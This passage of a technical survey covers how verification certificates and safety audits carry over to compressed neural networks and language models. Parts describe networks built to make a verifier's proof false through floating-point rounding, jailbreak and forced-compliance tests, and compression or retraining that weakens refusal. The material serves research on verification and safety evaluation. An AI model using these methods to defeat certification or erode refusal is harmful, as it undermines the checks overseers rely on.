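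Neither version of the tree gives IVAN an order in which to examine the leaves. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one with a tool called Olive, which starts with the leaves that came closest to a violation in the original network. One variant always takes the most suspicious leaf next, while the other sometimes tries less suspicious ones in case the old tree is misleading. In a worked example on the tool's website, *Network and specficiation*, a search from scratch needs six bound computations to find a counterexample and IVAN needs three, while Olive finds it at the first leaf it checks.

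On 1,445 problems from 15 image classifiers, Olive clearly outperformed IVAN where a counterexample existed and matched it where the property held. This is expected, because a proof requires checking every leaf, in whatever order. Olive is therefore most useful to an engineer who suspects that compression has broken the property.

### Rechecking why violations were impossible

MUC-G4 saves the reasons the original search found no violation. The verifier assumes that the property is false and tries combinations of ReLU states. When a combination contradicts this assumption, MUC-G4 removes states from it one at a time, as long as the contradiction remains. The remaining states form a minimal unsat core, a set that would no longer rule out a violation if any state were removed.

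The toy network has two such cores in the region from the first section. A violation there requires h₁ to be at most 2h₂.

- *The second neuron is on.* This is impossible, because its sum lies between −2 and −1.
- *The second neuron is off.* Then h₂ is 0 while h₁ is at least 1.5, so there is no violation.

The first neuron's state doesn't matter, so the cores don't include it. Together, the cores prove the property, since the second neuron must be either on or off.

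Deleting the weight from x₂ to h₂ changes the second neuron's sum to 5x₁, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The neuron is now always on (a sum of exactly 0 counts as on), and the margin is 5x₂ − 5x₁, which is at least 1.0. Both cores still rule out a violation, though each now does so for the reason the other did before. Two small linear programs confirm this and prove the property for the pruned network, whereas the old interval proof failed for this deletion.

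If the weight from x₂ to h₁ is deleted instead, the second neuron still can't be on. But when it is off, h₁ can now be 0, and the violation at x₁ = 0 appears. One of the two cores remains valid, but the property is false. The share of valid cores therefore measures how much work an engineer can save, not how close the network is to being safe.

When a core fails, MUC-G4 starts a new search of only the cases that contain that core. If the original network had a counterexample, the search begins with the combination of ReLU states in which it occurred.

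Li and Li tested the method on quantized versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using two of the standard properties. Every result kept at least 90% of its cores, and 17.4% kept all of them. Li and Li also deleted 20% of the connections from eight small MNIST classifiers and checked their robustness around four images.

| Share of old cores still valid | Quantized ACAS Xu networks | Pruned MNIST networks |
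|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 100% of cases | 47.2% of cases |
| 60–80% | 0 | 11.1% |
| 40–60% | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20–40% | 0 | 11.1% |
| Under 20% | 0 | 16.7% |

(The MNIST percentages fit a total of 36 cases, although eight networks and four images give 32 problems.)

Li and Li conclude that quantization mostly preserves which neurons are on and off, while pruning can disturb these patterns, perhaps by removing crucial connections. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression type, because the quantized and pruned networks also differ in size, task and the property being verified.

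MUC-G4 was on average 14.1 times as fast as a search from scratch on the quantized networks and 9.2 times as fast on the pruned ones, though in three of the pruned cases it was much slower. These averages are far higher than IVAN's, but they are measured against a weaker baseline, a plain solver that Li and Li built themselves without the search strategies of modern verifiers. Li and Li acknowledge that MUC-G4's overall speed may be unsatisfactory.

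Old contradictions need no rechecking if the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that solves a series of problems about one network, each covering a smaller region than the last. A contradiction is a combination of ReLU states that can't lead to a violation in a given region, so it also holds in any part of that region. The verifier can therefore apply old contradictions immediately, which made it up to 1.9 times as fast. This argument fails after compression, because changing a weight can let a combination that was ruled out lead to a violation.

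### When the certificate is statistical

An engineer can also reuse part of a certificate from randomized smoothing, the method that takes a vote over noisy copies of an input. Suppose that at least a share p of those copies receive the winning label, where p is more than one half. Then the vote can't change within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Since nobody can test every possible noisy copy, p is a lower limit estimated from a sample, often with 99.9% confidence.

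In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reuse this estimate for a compressed network. They run the compressed network on noisy copies already used for the original and count how often the two networks give different labels. From this count they compute an upper limit ζ on the probability of disagreement. In the worst case, every disagreement takes a vote away from the winner, so the winner's share in the compressed network is at least p − ζ. If p − ζ is above one half, the new certified distance is σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

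With σ = 1, p = 0.80 and ζ = 0.01, the certified distance drops from 0.84 to 0.81. The chances of error add up, so if each of the two estimates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the new certificate has at most a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

The method saves time because a probability near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near 0.5. Ugare and colleagues calculate that, for the same precision and confidence, 41,500 samples are needed when the true probability is 0.05 and 216,900 when it is 0.5. Reusing the same noise saves more time, because the original network's answers are already stored and only the compressed network has to run.

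Subtracting ζ gives up too much of the certified distance when the original vote was nearly unanimous. With p = 0.999, even a ζ of 0.01 cuts the distance from 3.09 to 2.29. When p is above a threshold of 0.99 or 0.995, the method therefore doesn't use the old certificate and estimates the compressed network's vote directly.

The table shows average speed-ups over ordinary smoothing for the same average certified distance, with σ = 1.

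| Network and dataset | 8-bit | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.65 | 2.5 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the best single result, the time to certify 500 images with the 8-bit ResNet-110 fell from 2.91 hours to 0.71 hours, a 4.1-fold speed-up. The gain is smaller with less noise, because the votes are then closer to unanimous, and with heavier pruning, because the pruned network disagrees with the original more often. The approach suits only an engineer who wants a quick answer, because ordinary smoothing certifies larger distances if the compressed network can use more than about 70% as many samples as the original did.

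For quantized networks, smoothing has one advantage over the exact methods. It runs the actual 8-bit network, so its estimate of ζ includes every rounding error in the computation. FANC, IVAN and MUC-G4 treat a quantized network as the original with slightly different weights. FANC's test networks convert their stored integers back to floating-point numbers before computing. A proof from any of these three methods covers the rounded weights but not the rounding of each neuron's output on an integer processor.

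### Why a distilled student gains little

Like the differential verifiers, FANC, IVAN and MUC-G4 require neurons in one network to correspond to neurons in the other. A template is a box with one range for each neuron in a layer. If that layer has 100 neurons in the teacher and 40 in the student, the box can't be applied to the student. Case splits, such as "neuron 17 in layer 3 is on", and minimal unsat cores have the same problem.

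Giving the student the same architecture as its teacher doesn't help much either. If the student is trained from new starting weights, a given neuron may compute something quite different from the same neuron in the teacher. The weights would then differ by far more than the 10% at which IVAN was usually slower than verifying from scratch.

Some verifiers split the range of an input instead of a ReLU, as IVAN's did for ACAS Xu. These splits work for any network with the same inputs, so an engineer could start verifying a student from the teacher's final set of input pieces. The pieces cover the whole region, so the result would be sound. But the verifier would have to compute new bounds for every piece, and the pieces would be smallest where the teacher was hard to analyse, which may not be where the student is hard to analyse. Ugare and colleagues tested only networks with identical architectures.

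The smoothing method compares only the labels, so the student's neurons don't have to match the teacher's. Its formula is valid for any student, but it gives a useful certificate only if the student agrees with the teacher on nearly all noisy copies. In the example with σ = 1 and p = 0.80, a disagreement limit of 0.10 would reduce the certified distance from 0.84 to 0.52, and a limit of 0.30 would leave no certificate at all. An engineer would do better to sample such a student's votes from scratch.

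## Does the certificate cover the program that runs on the device?

A certificate usually does not cover the exact program that runs on the device, even if nobody has compressed the network. Most verifiers analyze the network as if it computed with real numbers of unlimited precision. A device stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, rounds after almost every operation, and may add the same numbers in different orders on different runs. In ordinary 32-bit networks, the resulting errors are so small that they can invalidate only proofs with almost no margin. They become a serious problem at 16 bits, or when the network comes from someone who wants to deceive the verifier.

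### Rounding and the order of additions

Double precision, a standard 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. In this format,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

The first calculation rounds up twice. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 gives exactly 0.5, and the last addition rounds down. A rule that a score must never exceed 0.6 would therefore hold only with the second order of addition.

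A neuron with hundreds of inputs can add them in a huge number of orders. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the file format most verifiers read, doesn't specify which order to use. The software that runs the network may split a sum across processor cores, choose between several convolution algorithms, or merge neighbouring layers to save time.

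In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications through Nvidia's standard library on three generations of graphics processor. None of the seven produced bit-identical results on all three. When the results from two processors differed, 88% to 99% of the output values were different, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

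Rounding can also make a property false when only one order of operations is possible. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which computes x / (1 + |x|) and is sometimes used in place of a ReLU. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart, and the denominator is rounded up by enough to lower the output.

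### When rounding defeats a proof

The program on the device is another approximation of the original network, so the margin condition applies to it too. If rounding changes no output by more than 0.00001, every certificate with a margin above 0.00002 still holds.

But a complete verifier also proves properties with smaller margins than that. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that if a continuous network is robust around some input and doesn't give every input the same label, then there are inputs whose smallest margin is above zero but as close to zero as one likes. They found such inputs by darkening test images until a complete verifier could only just prove them robust. They then found images within the permitted distance that the running network labelled differently, which disproved the verifier's claims. Each way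 of running the network needed its own search because its rounding errors were different.

These images were chosen to be borderline. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether certificates based on a Lipschitz constant can also be false for ordinary test images. A search on three normally trained 32-bit classifiers found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the distances people certify in practice.

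The result was different for networks that Murray had altered to produce large rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. 32-bit rounding is probably a minor gap in the proof for an engineer who trained the network, but not for one who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate.

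### Sound on paper and sound on the device

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, separate two meanings of "sound". A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output of the real-valued network, while a practically sound one bounds every output the device could compute. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because its bounds would still be for the real-valued network.

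A correct bound can miss the device's output. For example, suppose a device keeps two significant decimal digits and adds 10, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose true sum is 11.2. Interval arithmetic on the same device rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

| Order of addition | Device's result | Interval computed in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 first | 10 | 10 to 13 |
| 10 last | 11 | 11 to 12 |

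Both intervals contain the true sum. But if the verifier adds 10 last and the device adds it first, the verifier "proves" that the result is at least 11, while the device outputs 10.

Szász and colleagues show that interval analysis is safe if it adds numbers in the same order as the device and uses the same precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or can vary, the verifier would need to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard. More precise methods, such as zonotopes, have the same weakness because they reduce to interval arithmetic when the numbers being added are constants.

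None of the verifiers they tested caught every network built to behave differently in another numerical environment.

### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

If nobody knows the order, a verifier can use an error bound wide enough for all of them. Murray's certifier does this for sums in standard floating-point arithmetic. It certifies an input x against changes of up to ε if

margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

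The margin is the one the device computes at x, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued margin. E₁ is the most that rounding can move the margin at x, and E₂ is the most that rounding can move the margin anywhere within ε of x. With a margin of 0.30 and L·ε = 0.25, the certificate holds if E₁ and E₂ are 0.01 each and fails if they are 0.03 each.

The device's function has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs. The argument therefore converts the device's margin at x to the real-valued margin, uses the real-valued function's Lipschitz constant to bound the change between x and the other input, and then converts back to the device's margin there. Each conversion adds an error term, so the bound needs two.

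The errors build up from layer to layer, much as quantization errors do. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, regardless of the order of addition. The constant u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻¹¹ in 16-bit. For the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 0.0002 at 32 bits and 3.5 at 16 bits. The formula ignores the very small errors that arise near zero, which the certifier adds separately. The certifier must also prove that no value overflows, because the formula fails if one does.

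The table shows certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten its bounds.

| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
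| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Including rounding in the certificate halves certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowers it only slightly on the other tasks. Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 loss to the inputs, which are large compared with the changes being certified and so produce rounding errors that are large relative to the margin. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class network has the same architecture and loses less than a point.

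Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. ERAN, which also accounts for rounding, kept only 1.3% to 70% of its certified accuracy on four of the five image datasets, even under a generous version of its rounding rules. But Murray's certifier proved nothing at 16 bits, and its theory doesn't cover merged operations or the special arithmetic of many accelerators. The experiments also used classifiers, so they don't show how well the method would work for a controller.

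Verifying the network's C code directly would cover more of these details, but the tools aren't ready for it. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 small verification problems, and on average the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. The largest network had 170,000 parameters.

### Generating code with a proved error

An engineer can start from the error that a controller's safety proof tolerates and generate code that stays within it. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a tool that does this for fixed-point arithmetic. The engineer supplies the real-valued network, the range of each input and the largest acceptable output error.

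1. Aster uses interval arithmetic to find how large each value can become, and reserves enough bits to hold it. An input between −0.6 and 9.55 needs five bits, including one for the sign. In a 32-bit word, that leaves 27 bits for the fraction.
2. It uses mixed-integer programming to choose the number of fractional bits for each layer, minimizing the total while keeping the output error within the limit.
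3. It works out the precision of the weights and intermediate sums, and writes the C code.

If Aster succeeds, the code can't overflow and its output stays within the stated error bound for every input in the range. That bound is a proved value for τ, so a closed-loop proof that allows for steering errors of up to 0.001 also covers code whose proved error bound is 0.001.

One test controller steers a simple car model and has 500 hidden neurons. With a limit of 0.001, Aster took under 50 seconds, while an existing general-purpose tool took more than 2.7 hours. The resulting circuit needed 27 machine cycles per decision instead of 178.

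Aster found a solution for 15 of 18 controllers at a limit of 0.001, and for 14 at 0.00001. Three controllers failed at both limits because their intermediate values could reach about a billion. Aster succeeded on one of these, a collision-avoidance network, when one of its input ranges was narrowed from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129]. An engineer could perhaps divide the full range into such pieces, but would have to store different code for each.

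Lohar and colleagues chose both error limits themselves because the controllers came without any. They didn't check whether each controller's safety proof tolerates an error of that size. The guarantee also extends only to the C code, so the engineer still has to trust the compiler that turns that code into a circuit.

### Fixing the order of operations

Deterministic execution makes the device perform the same operations in the same order every time. This gives the verifier a single function to analyse, a case that Szász and colleagues showed interval analysis can handle, but it doesn't make the network any safer.

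A small controller that runs on one processor core often has a fixed order of operations already, as long as nobody changes the compiler or its settings. Graphics processors are harder to control because their software often tests the speed of several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues found that this search picked the same version across three processors for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single processor changed the choice for one of the nine.

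They fixed the version in advance, split each long sum based only on the matrix's shape, and avoided the processors' specialized matrix units. Each of the seven test multiplications then gave identical bits on all three processors. Other parts of the network, such as normalization, could still differ. Other methods give identical results only while the model, software and device all stay the same, according to *DiFR* (2025).

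Published measurements of how much deterministic inference reduces speed come from language models and vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that throughput fell by about 61.5% in an early implementation and 34% in a later one. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, because the other ten had to use the slower method too. *EigenAI* (2026) reports keeping 95% to 98% of normal speed, but only for the matrix multiplications.

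The verifier also has to know the order, and some libraries don't publish it. *TAO* (2025) mentions tools such as FPRev that can work it out from a system's behaviour.

### When integers make the proof simpler

Integer addition is exact unless a result is too large to store, so the order of the additions doesn't change the total. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) calculates that a 32-bit total can hold the sum of up to 132,104 products of two 8-bit numbers, because each product in the networks studied is at most 128 × 127 = 16,256. Neurons in a small controller have to add far fewer products than that.

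The device must not clip the running total, however. If an 8-bit total clips at 127, then 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. A total that wraps around gives 100 both times, because the final result fits in 8 bits.

A "quantized" network may still use floating-point arithmetic. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) describes a common scheme in which the weights and neuron outputs are integers but the biases are not. After each sum, the device converts the result back to floating point and adds the bias.

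This conversion alone can make two programs give different results. Chen compared two standard programs for running 8-bit layers and found identical results in only 8 of a language model's 196 layers. The integer sums were the same, but the programs multiplied them by the scale factors in different ways and so rounded differently. Multiplying by a power of two only moves the binary point, so it normally causes no rounding. When Chen quantized the model again with powers of two as scale factors, all 196 layers matched. Across three models, using powers of two changed perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

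If the device uses only integer arithmetic, an exact claim about what it computes depends only on the stored numbers, their bit widths, and the rules for rounding and clipping. The bit-precise verifiers described earlier can check such a claim.

### What a certificate has to name

In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn that an engineer can prove a property of one version of a network while the device runs another. Their system uses one definition of the network for both the proof and the program, but the proof still assumes that the code running on the graphics processor is correct. Without such a system, a certificate has to identify the program it covers in enough detail for someone else to check that the device runs it.

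- **The weights file.** A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes, can identify it. If the verifier read a converted copy, the certificate should name both files and the conversion tool, because conversion can change what the network computes.
- **The number format.** This includes the width of the weights, neuron outputs, biases and running totals, as well as the rounding and overflow rules. A label such as "32-bit" may not be enough. According to Cooper and colleagues, recent Nvidia processors typically perform "32-bit" matrix multiplications after rounding the inputs to 10 bits of precision, unless the engineer turns this off.
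- **The order of operations.** The certificate can state it directly or name the compiler, libraries and settings that determine it. On a graphics processor, the order can also depend on how many inputs the device handles at once.
- **The hardware.** Specialized matrix units round differently from one generation to the next, and their makers don't fully document how.
- **The input preprocessing.** A proof about pixel values between 0 and 1 is worthless if the device supplies values between 0 and 255. Cordeiro and colleagues note that steps such as scaling and resizing happen outside the network, so a proof about the network alone doesn't cover them.

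An entry can name a class of settings if the proof covers all of them. For example, a certificate based on Murray's bounds can allow any order of addition, but it still has to specify 32-bit arithmetic and the rounding rule.

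## What does an audit of a large language model say about its compressed versions?

An audit of a large language model consists of tests and expert probing, which do not prove that the model is safe on all inputs. The audit therefore provides no formal certificate that could carry over to a compressed version, and that version may not reproduce the original's test scores. In studies from 2025 and 2026, 8-bit versions mostly kept the original's average safety scores, while the effect on 4-bit versions ranged from almost no change to the loss of most refusals. Retraining a model while compressing it weakened refusal even when the training data was harmless.

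### How large a network a verifier can handle

At the 2026 verification competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks that Ladner and colleagues list range from 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and in some of its problems only one pixel can vary. The benchmark for transformers, the design behind language models, uses two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them shallow and replaced a standard component to make verification easier. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 50 times the size of the competition's largest network.

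The competition also has a text benchmark. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses that list to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier tries to prove that this small network gives the right answer throughout a box of such lists that includes several paraphrases of a sentence, but it proves nothing about the language model.

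In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using a method related to the zonotopes described earlier. They let the numbers that represent each word vary by 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word. No other real sentence lies within that range, so the result doesn't cover any rewording of the prompt. It also isn't a full proof, because they estimate one error term from samples and double it for safety. On a version with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample.

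*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program. The resulting proofs cover a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and the paper states that they don't verify unmodified GPT-2.

Faster verifiers would still need a formal statement of the property to check, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful requests from all other text. Errors can also build up over a reply, as they do in a closed-loop controller, because each word becomes part of the input for the next.

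The margin condition doesn't help at this scale. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) tests a worst-case bound on how far quantization can move the gap between a model's "accept" and "reject" scores. Across eleven language models, the bound was far too loose to be informative.

### What quantization does to safety scores

Researchers measure refusal with lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and SORRY-Bench. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, and BBQ tests whether it relies on stereotypes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) and *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) report results from all three kinds of test before and after quantization. The table gives changes in percentage points from the 16-bit original.

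| Study | Model | Format | Harmful requests not refused | TruthfulQA accuracy | BBQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight models, 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 4-bit (NF4) | −1.2 to +18.5 | −1.3 to +0.9 | −0.8 to +2.6 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 8-bit | −1.3 | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4-bit (AWQ) | −3.7 | −1.2 | +2.0 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4-bit (INT4) | +4.3 | +0.4 | −3.0 |
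| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 8-bit | +3.1 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 4-bit (INT4) | +20.9 | +3.0 | −2.6 |

Truthfulness and bias scores barely changed. Refusal changed more, but the changes in Qwen3-4B could all be due to chance, since two separate samples of 300 prompts can easily differ by six points. That model's rate of deceptive answers rose from 42.7% to 53.7% at INT4, which is harder to attribute to chance.

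The 21-point rise for Qwen3-1.7B comes from a model that had largely stopped working and that any ordinary quality check would have rejected. At INT4, 42% of its replies to the harmful requests were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, up from 3% before quantization, and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%.

The more dangerous case is a compressed model that still writes well but has stopped refusing. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for such cases among 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven of the combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of these, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality dropped by less than two points or improved. For Llama-3.2-1B, refusal fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ.

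The number of bits doesn't explain these losses. GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers, and its Q4_K_M variant also uses roughly 4 bits. Kadadekar used a language model to label the replies, and by those labels no Q4_K_M version's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points. Abbas and colleagues found that a third 4-bit method, NF4, changed the rate at which Llama-3.2-1B refused AdvBench requests by only 0.4 points.

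### Two models that moved in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) is the most careful of these comparisons, with a plan registered in advance and an 8-bit version of each model as a control. One test supplied the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and checked whether the model continued it. The other used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal training. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies in percentage points, with 95% ranges where Kaya reports them.

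| Model | 8-bit, opening supplied | 4-bit, opening supplied | 4-bit, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 (2.8 to 9.8) | −2.3 (−6.5 to 2.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 (0.2 to 7.5) |

Quantization made Qwen2.5-3B easier to push into harmful replies and made Llama-3.2-3B more resistant to jailbreaks. The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its added resistance was not a useful safety improvement. The Qwen3-4B jailbreak result is not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

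Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding error moved the models up or down by several points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the direction of the estimated change. So the outcome depends on the particular errors a quantization method makes, which an engineer can't infer from the bit width. One 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 4.1 points, while a Q4_K_M build with the same number of bits per weight didn't shift significantly.

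### Severe quantization

At 2 bits, the damage is usually larger and easier to see. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists labelled Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,067 difficult safety questions. They judged 7.4% of the answers unsafe at 16 bits, 7.8% at 4 bits using the QUIK method, and 13.5% at 2 bits using QUIP#. Garbled answers rose from 0.7% at 16 bits to 6.3% at 2 bits.

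The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. When a language model judged the answers, a 2-bit version made with AQLM answered 89.0% of the questions safely, compared with 84.4% for a 4-bit version made with QUIP#. QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama but the worst for Mistral-7B, where it lowered the share of safe answers from 84.8% to 76.4%. A good result for a quantization method on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

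*QuantiBias* (2026) reports that quantization left refusal and multiple-choice bias scores unchanged, but that those scores don't capture the bias a model shows in open-ended answers. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) finds that quantization generally made models less safe, especially outside English. An English-only audit could miss much of that loss.

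### When the measurement changes instead of the model

A safety score depends on the tool used to classify the replies, and compression can change how accurate that tool is. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after quantization, but the quantized model words its refusals slightly differently. As a result, a keyword detector recognises 90% of the original model's refusals but only 80% of the quantized model's. If the detector makes no other errors, the measured refusal rate falls from 72% to 64%, even though the true rate is unchanged.

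Abbas and colleagues found that one family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which their first keyword list didn't match. After they corrected the detector, it showed refusal falling by 4.7 points on average at 4 bits. Calibrating the results against human labels gave a rise in harmful replies of only 2.6 points. (Some replies neither refuse nor help, so the two figures need not match exactly.)

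The automatic judge can also understate the shift. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points by Kaya's human labels, though with a range from 6 to 33, compared with 6.2 by the automatic judge. The judge tended to miss replies that had started to comply when they hit the length limit.

Multiple-choice tests are no more reliable. Abbas and colleagues used four scoring rules to measure how well one model recognised false statements, on the same 2,000 questions. Depending on the rule, 4-bit quantization changed the model's accuracy by +9.8, +0.8, −7.3 or −13.6 points.

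### Stable averages and changed answers

A compressed model can keep the same average score as the original and still behave differently on individual prompts. Kaya's 8-bit versions had almost the same rates of harmful replies as the originals, yet the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that judge which of two answers is better. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.4% of its decisions but moved its accuracy by only 0.07 points, because it gained about as many correct decisions as it lost.

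The paper explains these changes with a statistical version of the margin condition. Let m be the original model's margin between the two answers, and suppose that quantization adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The decision flips when the error is large enough to cancel the margin, which happens with probability

Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A decision with a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ flips 2.3% of the time. For the paper's main group of models, this formula predicted somewhat more flips than occurred. Unlike τ, σ is not a worst-case limit, so the formula can estimate how many decisions will change but can't guarantee that a particular one won't.

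### When retraining accompanies compression

Some quantization methods also train the model on example conversations to recover lost quality. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied three such methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization. The table shows how often the quantized versions complied.

| Method | 8-bit, harmless examples | 4-bit, harmless examples | 4-bit, ten harmful examples |
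|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

Going from 8 bits to 4 added less than two percentage points, so rounding probably explains little of the increase from 0.3%. The retraining is the more likely cause, even though its examples were ordinary conversations. Scores on a standard test of conversation quality changed by less than 4%, so a quality check would not have revealed the increase.

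Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which involves no retraining, but they used sampling settings chosen to weaken refusal. Under those settings, the original complied 29.8% of the time and the 4-bit version 42.4%, so AWQ accounts for an increase of about 13 points. Comparing the 4-bit version's rate with 0.3% would wrongly attribute an increase of 42 points to AWQ.

Pruning carries a similar risk. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters can compromise its safety. The paper compares pruning methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, at a pruning ratio of 0.3. A method that protects the parts of the network involved in refusal achieved refusal rates up to 50% higher than an ordinary pruning method with the same computing budget. As with quantization, the amount of compression alone is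 a poor predictor of how refusal will change.

### What passes from teacher to student

Distillation creates a new model, which can lose the teacher's safe behaviour and pick up traits that nobody intended to pass on. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make smaller models resist jailbreaks by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the smaller models became less safe after the training.

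Distillation can erode a student model's safety training even when the subject matter is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling safety-trained students on ordinary tasks made them better at those tasks but also more likely to answer harmful requests.

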